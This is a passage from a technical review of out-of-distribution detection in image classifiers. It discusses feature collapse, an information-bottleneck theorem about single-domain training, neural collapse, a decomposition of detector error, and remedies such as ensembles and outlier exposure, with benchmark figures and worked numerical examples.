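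*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet networks in a similar test, using alterations that targeted only the classifier. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, depending on the detector and network. ViM, the nearest-neighbour score and a third feature-based score each did 26 to 28 points worse than on standard OOD datasets. The paper's new detector had the best average AUROC on each of the four networks, between 0.62 and 0.72, but isn't robust to attacks aimed at it.

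### Misses on unaltered images

Detectors also miss many unmodified natural images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is an OOD benchmark drawn from ImageNet's validation set. Across 21 detectors and every network tested, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. The network that did best on other OOD datasets had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on those, but 65.0% on this one. These results are better evidence of everyday reliability than the matching experiments, but weaker evidence of why detectors fail. A detector can miss an image either because the features have lost the difference between it and in-distribution images or because the score doesn't use that difference.

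Errors in the test data can also look like detector misses. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 OOD datasets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, with no change to the detectors.

How often detectors miss natural images also depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 networks that share an architecture and training data but differ in their training methods. Many detectors that worked well after standard training did worse after other kinds, though detectors using richer internal features declined less. Detection was not reliably better on networks with higher accuracy on ID images. The length of the feature vector can't explain these differences, because the shared architecture fixes it.

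## Why does training to classify discard what detection needs?

A classifier's training loss falls when its features separate the known classes, but not when they also preserve information that would reveal a foreign image. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate this with inputs made of two values, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random flips, so the most accurate possible classifier uses the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂. An encoder that keeps only x₁ therefore loses no accuracy, but it gives (1, 1000) the same feature as (1, 0), even though the first input's x₂ is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

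Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this mapping of OOD inputs onto the features of ID inputs "feature collapse". It can happen without anyone designing the image, unlike the collisions that Liang and colleagues searched for. Whether it is a fault depends on what the inputs represent. If x₂ is a medical measurement, the detector should flag a value of 1,000, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which inputs the detector should flag.

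A network may ignore x₂, as in the example, but it doesn't have to. Consider a linear encoder, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₂ varies during training, a nonzero w₂ makes the classes harder to separate, so training pushes it towards zero. But if x₂ is 0 in every training image, w₂ has no effect on the loss. It keeps its random starting value unless the training procedure includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies w₂ by 0.99995, about 61% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. With weight decay, the encoder's response to a feature absent from the training data can therefore depend on how long training lasted.

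### A theorem about training on one domain

Yang and colleagues' colon-tissue classifier often failed to flag photographs of textures as out-of-distribution. To explain such failures, they offer a theorem about datasets whose images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs.

The theorem uses entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. Mutual information, I(a; z) = H(a) − H(a | z), is how much learning z reduces uncertainty about a, on average. It is zero when a and z are independent.

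The information bottleneck is a training objective built from these quantities. It seeks a z that minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where x is the image, y is the label and β sets the value of information about the label relative to the cost of keeping information about the image. A representation z is "sufficient" if it contains everything that the image reveals about the label.

Yang and colleagues assume that an image consists of two independent parts, class features and domain features, and that the class features alone determine the label. They also assume that the encoder is deterministic, so an image always gets the same representation z. They then prove that any sufficient z that minimises the objective has no mutual information with the domain features.

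Suppose a dataset has two equally common types of tissue, and half the slides of each type have a light stain and half a dark one. A representation that records only the tissue type has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that also records the stain has 2 bits. Both contain 1 bit about the label. The objective to be minimized is 1 − β for the first and 2 − β for the second, so dropping the stain is better for any β.

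The general proof follows the same lines:

- The image determines z, so I(x; z) equals H(z).
- Every sufficient z contains the same information about the label, H(y). Sufficient representations therefore differ only in H(z).
- H(z) can't be lower than H(y), and recording only the label reaches this minimum.
- Any z that reaches the minimum has no uncertainty left once the label is known, so it is a function of the label. The label depends only on the class features, which are independent of the domain features, so z is independent of the domain features too.

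Yang and colleagues use a longer argument, sorting encoders by the features they depend on and ruling out those that use domain features. The shorter argument makes it clearer how extreme the optimum is. With six classes, the training images have only six distinct feature vectors. All differences within a class disappear, whether or not they relate to the domain. The single-domain condition matters because it makes domain features useless for predicting the label. In ImageNet, by contrast, an underwater background helps to identify a fish.

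### What zero information leaves open

Ordinary training doesn't minimise this objective. The usual loss doesn't penalise keeping information about the image, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Mutual information is also a poor measure of how much a detector can use. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models give each input its own feature vector. A smooth image network that did the same would lose no information, even if the features of two domains differed only in the fifth decimal place.

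The theorem has a more basic gap. It measures information over the training distribution, whereas a detector has to deal with images from outside it. In the earlier example of two encoders, x₂ was 0 for every ID input. A constant has no entropy, so its mutual information with z was zero for both z = x₁ and z = x₁ + 0.5x₂, yet only the first encoder made (1, 5) undetectable. Even an encoder that copied the whole image would have zero mutual information with x₂. Yang and colleagues exclude constants from their proof, but letting x₂ vary doesn't close the gap. In the Gaussian example of van Amersfoort and colleagues, take

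z = x₁ + max(0, |x₂| − 10).

Fewer than one in 10²² training inputs has an x₂ above 10 or below −10, so z equals x₁ on the training data and contains practically no information about x₂. But the input (1, 1000) maps to z = 991, which any distance score would flag.

The theorem therefore explains detection failures only if we also assume that the encoder ignores new values of the domain features as it ignores familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up by the same team, defends this assumption for a linear encoder with weight decay. A weight on a direction that doesn't predict the label adds to the penalty without improving classification, so that weight is zero in the best encoder. An OOD shift in that direction then leaves z unchanged.

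Even for linear encoders, this argument holds only if the irrelevant directions are also useless in combination with others. Suppose that x₁ is the label (1 or −1) plus some noise, and x₂ is the same noise. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the label, but x₁ − x₂ equals the label exactly. An encoder that computes x₁ − x₂ maps (1, 1000) to −999, while it maps every training input to 1 or −1. Something similar could happen with tissue slides if a network had to use the overall stain to interpret a cell's colour.

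### What Fano's inequality adds

Yang and colleagues extend their argument to partial compression with Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a prediction to the information behind it. For a detector that decides whether each input is ID or OOD, with half the inputs of each kind, it reduces to

h(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z),

where d records whether the input is ID or OOD, e is the error rate and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If z contains 0.1 bits about d, the error rate is at least 31.6%. An error rate of 5% requires at least 0.71 bits.

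Fano's inequality and the theorem measure information over different sets of inputs. The inequality needs a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, but the training data all come from one domain. On those data d is constant and has zero entropy, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound on the error. Even if z is independent of the stain among tissue slides, that doesn't determine I(d; z) for a mixture of slides and X-rays.

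Like the total variation bound, the inequality helps interpret successful tests, but a poor result doesn't prove that information is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, although they write elsewhere that poor performance implies low information.

On textures, the colon classifier's maximum softmax probability has an FPR95 of 96.1%. With equal numbers of slides and textures, that corresponds to an error rate of about 50.6%, so the inequality guarantees almost no information. The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 of 13.2% corresponds to an error rate of 9.1%, which guarantees at least 0.56 of the 1 bit needed to tell slides from textures. Both scores use the same features, so those features contain at least 0.56 bits, apart from sampling error. Lost information therefore doesn't explain most of the softmax score's failure on textures.

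### Eleven single-domain datasets

To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues built Domain Bench from 11 single-domain datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, butterflies, playing cards, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. For each dataset, they trained on about two-thirds of the classes and used the rest as OOD inputs from the same domain. They took OOD inputs from other domains from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. They repeated each experiment five times, holding out different classes each time.

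They fine-tuned two networks: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a wide variety of images. They also tested a "domain filter", which uses a copy of DINOv2 without fine-tuning. The filter measures the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's feature space, and flags the image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training images. Images that pass go on to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's features.

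| Features and score | FPR95 on held-out classes | FPR95 on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, domain filter then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning, nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |

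These averages omit the rock dataset, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier. Its pictures range from close-ups to whole formations, and one picture in the marble class appears to be a countertop. This variety raised the filter's distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, so the filter let through many images from other domains. FPR95 for those images was 52.5% on rocks with the filter and nearest neighbours. Including rocks would raise the average from 2.5% to about 7%, still far below the 29% that nearest neighbours alone would average. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile lowered FPR95 for rocks to 27.9% but caused more false alarms.

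The paper's abstract wrongly gives an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The detailed results give 38.2% for MNIST. The 53.0% figure is the colon classifier's average over all eight outside collections.

The filter's success shows only that DINOv2's features separate the domains, which they would do whatever the reason for the classifier's failures. It is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than Yang and colleagues believe. The last two rows of the table are a better test because only the fine-tuning differs, while the architecture, starting weights and type of score are the same. Learning the classes raised FPR95 on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% but lowered it on held-out classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. Training to classify thus made distances between features more informative about classes and less informative about domains, as the explanation predicts.

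DINOv2 might do well because its training data included images like those in the test. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to address this objection. With colon tissue as the ID data, a nearest-neighbour detector using the unmodified DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 0.1% on the X-rays.

Detectors sometimes had more trouble with images that were plainly unlike the training data than with images that differed subtly. For the ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, detection by maximum probability had an FPR95 of 41.3% on unfamiliar types of land and 49.8% on pictures that weren't of land at all, which a person could easily tell apart from the training images.

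### Erased or only weakened?

In their first paper, Yang and colleagues describe domain information as completely discarded. *Beyond the Class Subspace* makes the weaker claim that training shrinks the directions in which domains differ. It measures this with the effective rank of the features, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i. If all the variance is spread evenly over five directions, the effective rank is 5.

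ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, their effective rank was 5.2. The differences between six class averages span at most five directions, so nearly all the variation in the features was between classes. For six of the eight datasets in the study, the effective rank of the features was close to the number of classes.

However, the paper found that OOD features extended farther outside the main subspace than ID features, on average, in 38 of 40 experiments, with five experiments for each of the eight datasets. A higher average doesn't guarantee good detection, but it contradicts the idea that these networks completely erased the difference between ID and OOD features.

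When training shrinks a direction in feature space without removing it, detection depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose training shrinks everything in one direction a hundredfold, so the ID features' standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01 and the OOD features' distance from the ID mean falls from 5 to 0.05. Mutual information doesn't change, and the squared Mahalanobis distance in this direction stays at 25 because it divides by the variance. The squared straight-line distance falls from 25 to 0.0025, so the direction has almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour score. Practical Mahalanobis detectors often add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by values near zero. With a constant of 0.01, the direction's contribution falls to about 0.25, so this score also loses most of the signal.

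This may partly explain why the Mahalanobis score did better than nearest neighbours on other domains in the table above (16.2% against 25.8%). The argument in *Beyond the Class Subspace* covers common distance and logit scores, and it assumes that ID and OOD features both vary little outside the class directions. It doesn't rule out a score that recovers the weakened signal.

The degree of collapse doesn't predict detection well by itself. The rock classifier's features hardly collapsed, with an effective rank about 62 times the number of classes and 90% of their variance within classes. Yet in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 44.2% on other domains for rocks, compared with 3.8% for kidney tissue, where the collapse was severe. Keeping more directions was clearly not enough for good detection on rocks, though something other than collapse may be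 responsible for the poor results, since the rock dataset is small (about 1,550 training images) and unusually varied.

An intervention gives firmer evidence. In "teacher-guided training", *Beyond the Class Subspace* has the classifier learn a second task alongside the labels. From its own features, it must predict what is left of an untouched DINOv2's features after removing the directions that separate the class averages. DINOv2 and the extra task play no part once training ends. For colon tissue, the effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Over all eight datasets, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 for ResNet-50 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on held-out classes. (This paper counts false alarms with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.)

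The extra task changes the training objective and keeps the feature vector the same length, but the teacher also adds information about images that the classifier never saw. When the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, the gain on other domains was under one percentage point.

### When losing information makes detection easier

Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks*, agree that a trained network eliminates most of the information in OOD images, but they argue that this loss makes those images stand out.

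Suppose one feature responds to fur and another to wings. A cat gives (10, 0) and a bird gives (0, 10), while every photograph of a house number gives something close to (0.3, 0.1). The encoder has discarded nearly everything about the house numbers, including which digits they show, but a detector can easily tell them from animals. Like the imaginary one-bit encoder for tissue slides, it keeps what detection needs. The encoder in the example of van Amersfoort and colleagues loses that information, because (1, 1000) has an ordinary x₁. Detection therefore depends on whether an OOD image produces the same class features as a familiar one.

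Uematsu and colleagues followed CIFAR-10 images and OOD images through the layers of several convolutional networks. At a certain depth, the weights and features became concentrated in far fewer directions. Detection performance with the Mahalanobis distance varied greatly between layers and OOD datasets before this transition, but AUROC was consistently high after it. Stability improved most for images from CIFAR-100, which are the most like CIFAR-10.

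According to their account, the information that survives from an OOD image is mostly what the image shares with the rest of its dataset, such as the presence of digits. If so, the classifier should assign most images from an OOD dataset to a few classes. Uematsu and colleagues measured how unevenly a VGG-13 network distributed its labels, on a scale where 0 means it uses all ten classes equally and 3 means it assigns every image to one class. The score was 0.01 for CIFAR-10, 0.52 for CIFAR-100, 1.32 for house numbers and 1.54 for handwritten digits.

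They also built a score from the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the directions the weights use most. Its AUROCs on the last three datasets were 0.901, 0.960 and 0.978, compared with 0.886, 0.944 and 0.927 for the maximum probability. Including the weakest directions as well lowered the score's AUROCs to 0.70, 0.62 and 0.47, so discarding them improved detection here. But with many ID classes, the dimension dropped less and detection was poorer.

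In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained a separate one-class detector on each layer of a ResNet for CIFAR-10. A single layer, well before the last, gave the lowest error for all four OOD datasets. They argue that the final layers specialise in separating classes, while earlier ones represent the dataset as a whole.

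The disagreement may come partly from the detectors. In the final layer, CIFAR-10 images form ten separate clusters with OOD images among them. Abdelzad and colleagues' detector doesn't use class labels, so it has to enclose all ten clusters at once, whereas the Mahalanobis score measures the distance to each class separately. Uematsu and colleagues found that some early layers did extremely well on OOD images that differ greatly from the training data. An early layer that works well for textures or digits may still do badly on unfamiliar animals.

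### Neural collapse

If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, its final features tend towards a simple arrangement that researchers call neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four properties:

- The features of each class shrink towards their average.
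- The class averages lie at equal distances from the overall average and as far apart from each other as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and for C classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class average.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

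In a fully collapsed network, all training images of a class have the same feature vector, which contains no information about anything except the label. This is the minimal representation in the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Some networks close to this state are still good at detection, which suggests that losing all other information on the training data is not enough to ruin it.

Neural collapse describes only training images, so it doesn't predict where OOD images land. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, expect them to land away from the class directions and closer to the origin, because no training step pushes them outwards. Their score combines the feature vector's length with its alignment to the predicted class's weight vector. On a CIFAR-10 network after 50 rounds of training, the score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10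 images with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for the maximum probability. The expectation held less well on Domain Bench. With ResNet-50, the score's average FPR95 on other domains was 36.1%, slightly better than the maximum probability's 38.9%, but on held-out classes it was considerably worse (74.5% against 61.8%).

Harun and colleagues measured collapse and detection at different layers of one network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More strongly collapsed layers detected OOD images better (correlation 0.77) but were less useful for learning to classify new kinds of image (correlation −0.60). Deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse, so these correlations don't isolate its effect.

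A comparison between networks suggests that detection depends partly on the choice of score. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that a convolutional network trained on 200 classes came close to neural collapse. For that network, scores based on class averages or neighbouring training images worked best on the more distant OOD datasets. Fine-tuned vision transformers collapsed less, and scores based on gradients or on reconstructing the features did better. They explain the first result by assuming that OOD features fall into the gaps between the class directions.

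Tighter clusters help detection only if OOD images land away from them. Suppose that two classes have averages of 2 and −2 on a single feature, and that an OOD image lands at 0. If the standard deviation within each class shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the image goes from two standard deviations away from the nearest class average to twenty. An OOD image that lands at 2 is exactly at a class average in both cases, so tightening the clusters doesn't make it easier to detect. Training that tightens the clusters can also move OOD images from 0 to 2, because the encoder stops responding to whatever made them different.

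*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that detectors miss simple geometric structures because of the compression in neural collapse. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together. It did slightly better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on held-out classes (a nearest-neighbour FPR95 of 61.5% against 64.4%) but worse on other domains (32.9% against 25.8%). However, the contrastive network was trained from scratch, while the ordinary one started from ImageNet weights, so its worse results on other domains may partly come from training on less varied images.

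## How much of the failure is lost information, and how much is asking the wrong question?

A detector can miss an OOD image even when the features preserve what distinguishes it, because the detector's score measures something other than whether the image is OOD. Li and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that nearly all detectors built on classifiers have this problem. Feature scores measure how unusual an image's features are, and logit scores measure how clearly one of the known labels fits. Neither measures how likely the image is to come from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs might confidently label an airplane a dog because the airplane shares a few traits that separate dogs from cats.

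Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier learns from labels, but the best score doesn't depend on them. That score is the ratio of an image's probabilities under the OOD and ID distributions. A perfect generative model of the ID images would supply only the ID probability, which is one reason Li and colleagues also reject generative models as a remedy.

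### Splitting a detector's error into parts

To estimate how much each problem contributes, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. Their OOD sets were textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger parent collection, that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network and OOD set, they compared three AUROCs:

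- The Mahalanobis score with all the features.
- The Mahalanobis score with only some directions in feature space. They found the directions in which the ID and OOD features together varied most, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best AUROC.
- A linear "oracle", a classifier trained on both ID and OOD features to tell them apart, and tested on feature vectors held back from its training.

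They attribute the oracle's shortfall from 1 to "indistinguishable features", and the gain from choosing directions to "irrelevant features". Whatever remains is other error.

For example, suppose a network has 512 independent features, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD images differ only in that one feature is 3 higher on average. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID image averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds only 9 on average, so the full score, which uses all 512 features, has an AUROC of about 0.58. Computing the distance over only 32 directions, including the shifted one, raises the AUROC to about 0.76. A linear classifier that used only the shifted feature would reach 0.98. Under the method, the full score's error of 0.42 would be divided into 0.02 from indistinguishable features, 0.18 from irrelevant features and 0.22 from other error.

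In the real networks, choosing which feature directions to use raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained the information, but the ordinary score mixed it with variation that didn't help detection.

However, the useful directions depend on the OOD set. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts an image's distance from the training data as a whole, adjust for irrelevant directions using only ID data. On the transformers, they improved detection negligibly or made it worse.

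The improved score in this comparison uses a sample of the OOD images on which it will be tested, which no formula based on ID data could do. Part of the error that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant features therefore comes from the absence of OOD examples, so "the wrong question" is a slightly misleading diagnosis, although a better formula might recover some of the 10 points.

### What a linear oracle can miss

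A nonlinear detector might reduce the oracle's remaining error, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call that error irreducible and say that no feature-based method could remove it. In the earlier example, two classes have averages of 2 and −2 on a single feature, and the OOD images are at 0. A linear score can only rank images by their position along that feature, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the classes are compact, the distance to the nearest class average easily separates the OOD images from both classes.

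The oracle's AUROC is therefore a lower bound on how much information the features retain. By the formula linking AUROC to total variation distance, an oracle AUROC of 0.95 implies a distance of at least 0.68 between the ID and OOD features, ignoring sampling error. An oracle AUROC of 0.6 sets no upper limit on the distance. A high AUROC can also mislead, since the oracle may be separating the collections by differences in cameras or cropping rather than by what the images show.

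Li and colleagues' clearest example of lost information is a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They explain that the network had no reason to learn what separates cats from dogs, and they plot the two groups of features, which overlap almost entirely. This explanation is plausible, but the AUROC and the plot don't establish it. The plot shows only the two directions of greatest variation, and the features could differ in others.

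*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a case where the score is clearly the main problem. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, a linear classifier trained to separate the two datasets' features had an AUROC of 0.953. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had an AUROC of only 0.635, which is 0.365 short of perfect. Apart from sampling error, at least 0.318 of that shortfall came from the score rather than from lost information.

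Balachandran also offers a partial explanation. If OOD features have the same spread as ID features but a different mean, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector with a single Gaussian depends only on how far the mean has moved relative to that spread, not on the direction it moved. A classifier trained with OOD examples can learn that direction and ignore variation in all the others.

The gap can be small. In 19 other tests on images, text and scanned documents, it was about 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near OOD inputs, and 0.29 in the worst case. These figures are approximate because the linear classifier and some of the detectors used different measurements from the same network, but they suggest that ID data alone can be enough for a good score when the OOD inputs are far from the ID data.

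Some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. One detector of unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, even though a linear classifier separated the test's two groups perfectly. Balachandran traced the result to memos, which the test counted as OOD although both the network and the detector had trained on them. Retraining without the memos raised the detector's AUROC to 0.911.

### Doubt about the label is not unfamiliarity

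A familiar image can get the same logit score as an unfamiliar one when its label is ambiguous, as with a dog that could be either of two breeds. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with more than one valid label, such as pictures that show several objects. Logit scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

That figure covers only the hardest part of the ID data. AUROC over all ID images is an average of the AUROC for each group of images, weighted by the group's size. If a fifth of the images had an AUROC of 0.6 and the rest 0.85, the overall figure would be 0.80. The ambiguous images would still matter to anyone handling the false alarms.

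*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar overlap in classifiers trained with some wrong labels, where ID images misclassified with low confidence have much the same scores as OOD images. Training methods designed to cope with wrong labels can raise accuracy without removing this overlap.

The opposite error, confidence about an unfamiliar image, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Logit scores from networks trained on ImageNet did no better than chance on textures from the "striped" category. The maximum probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD sets.

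They also found high miss rates in language. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested four logit scores on two other datasets. FPR95 was 95% to 96% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, FPR95 is 83% to 88% in the paper's detailed results but above 92% in its text.

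The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. The change is therefore a covariate shift, and the model may well label the captions correctly, in which case accepting them would be right for many users. QNLI is a fairer test because it has a different task, deciding whether the sentence answers the question.

Some defenders of OOD detection reply that users often want protection both from uncertainty about an input's class and from uncertainty about whether the input is in-distribution (ID) at all. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats OOD detection and predicting classification errors as complementary and evaluates them together. If a hospital sends every flagged file to a pathologist, flagging an ambiguous slide may be as useful as flagging a chest X-ray. Paplhám and colleagues agree that the best score changes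 when detection is tied to the classifier's own task. This reply is reasonable for ambiguous ID images, but it doesn't address images of dogs that a classifier confidently labels as trucks.

### Remedies that need no OOD examples

Combining a feature score with a logit score might help if each detected images that the other missed. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the Mahalanobis score and the maximum probability on a common scale and adding them. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another hybrid, didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either. CORE, a later hybrid, had the best average in its own comparison, so combining scores can improve detection. But adding two scores can't reveal a difference that neither measures.

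Ensembles and Bayesian methods try to separate doubt about the label from lack of knowledge. They make predictions with many versions of a model and measure how much the versions disagree. In terms of entropy,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

Researchers call the first term on the right aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two versions of a two-class model both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic and come from the disagreement between the versions. The first pattern fits an ambiguous image, and the second an image about which the training data provide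 little information.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement between versions of a model disappears as the amount of ID data grows. Unlimited training data would determine the model's weights exactly, so all versions would agree, even about OOD images. But OOD images would still exist, so disagreement can't be the same thing as unfamiliarity. In their experiment, they trained a Bayesian last layer on features from a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.

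The objection assumes that ID data eventually determine every weight that matters. That is plausible for a last layer whose features all vary in the training data, as in the experiment, but it need not be true of a whole network. In the earlier example, x₂ is 0 in every training image, so ID data never determine its weight. Different versions of the model can therefore keep different weights for x₂ and disagree about the input (1, 5). If the training method preserved this variety, disagreement would reveal the OOD input even with unlimited ID data.

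Empirical results are mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) found that, for labelling points in laser scans, epistemic uncertainty separated ID from OOD inputs better than predictive entropy. This supports using disagreement instead of total uncertainty, but doesn't show that disagreement is the ideal score.

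To test how far the two goals differ, Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods, including ensembles, by how well each detected OOD images and how well each predicted "regret", the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. They estimated regret using CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method can therefore be good at estimating what its model has failed to learn and still be a poor OOD detector.

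### Remedies that train on OOD examples

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a collection of OOD images and teaches it to be uncertain about them. Its loss is

L = E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_OOD[CE(f(x′), u)],

where f(x) here stands for the classifier's whole output, CE is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers, and u gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The first term rewards correct labels for ID images. The second rewards equal probabilities for OOD images, and α sets its weight.

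Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained this way still has the wrong design, because it can only express unfamiliarity as doubt among the known labels. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a more favourable account. Imagine many training images that look exactly like x. A share P(ID | x) of them come from the ID data and have ordinary labels, while the rest have u as their target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the ideal classifier gives class y a probability of

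P(ID | x) × p(y | x, ID) + (1 − P(ID | x)) / K.

The trained classifier's maximum probability thus combines an estimate of whether the image is OOD with uncertainty about its label. Suppose there are ten classes and an image is equally likely to be ID or OOD. If the best label would have a probability of 0.98 were the image ID, and every label would have a probability of 1/10 were it OOD, the maximum probability is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5/10, or 0.54. An image that is certainly ID, but whose best label has a probability of 0.54, gets the same score.

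An extra "other" class avoids this confusion. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal probability of the extra class is P(OOD | x), and that training the energy score on OOD images leads to the same ranking. Both methods therefore address the right question. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik likewise defend comparing an image's likelihood under the ID data with its likelihood under a stand-in for OOD data. But each of these methods is ideal only for the OOD distribution used in training.

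Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this limit using a large, varied collection of web photographs as the training outliers. The collection included none of the OOD sets in the table below. The figures are FPR95, and the last column uses the probability of the extra class as the score.

| ID data | OOD images | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
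| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% |

Training on outliers greatly improved detection of images that were clearly different from the known classes, even though these images also differed from the training outliers. On near OOD images, outlier exposure helped little or not at all, and the extra class did worse than an ordinary classifier. One likely reason is that the two CIFAR datasets share a source and look similar in style, so a network can separate CIFAR-10 from web photographs using traits that CIFAR-100 also has. Scoring images by the highest probability among the known classes, instead of by the extra class's probability, brings uncertainty about the label back into the score. This lowered FPR95 from 72.0% to 55.2% for CIFAR-10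 against CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues ran a much smaller test of the extra class. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The model recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This shows that the choice of outliers matters, but it is weak evidence about a broad collection because training included only two kinds of outlier.

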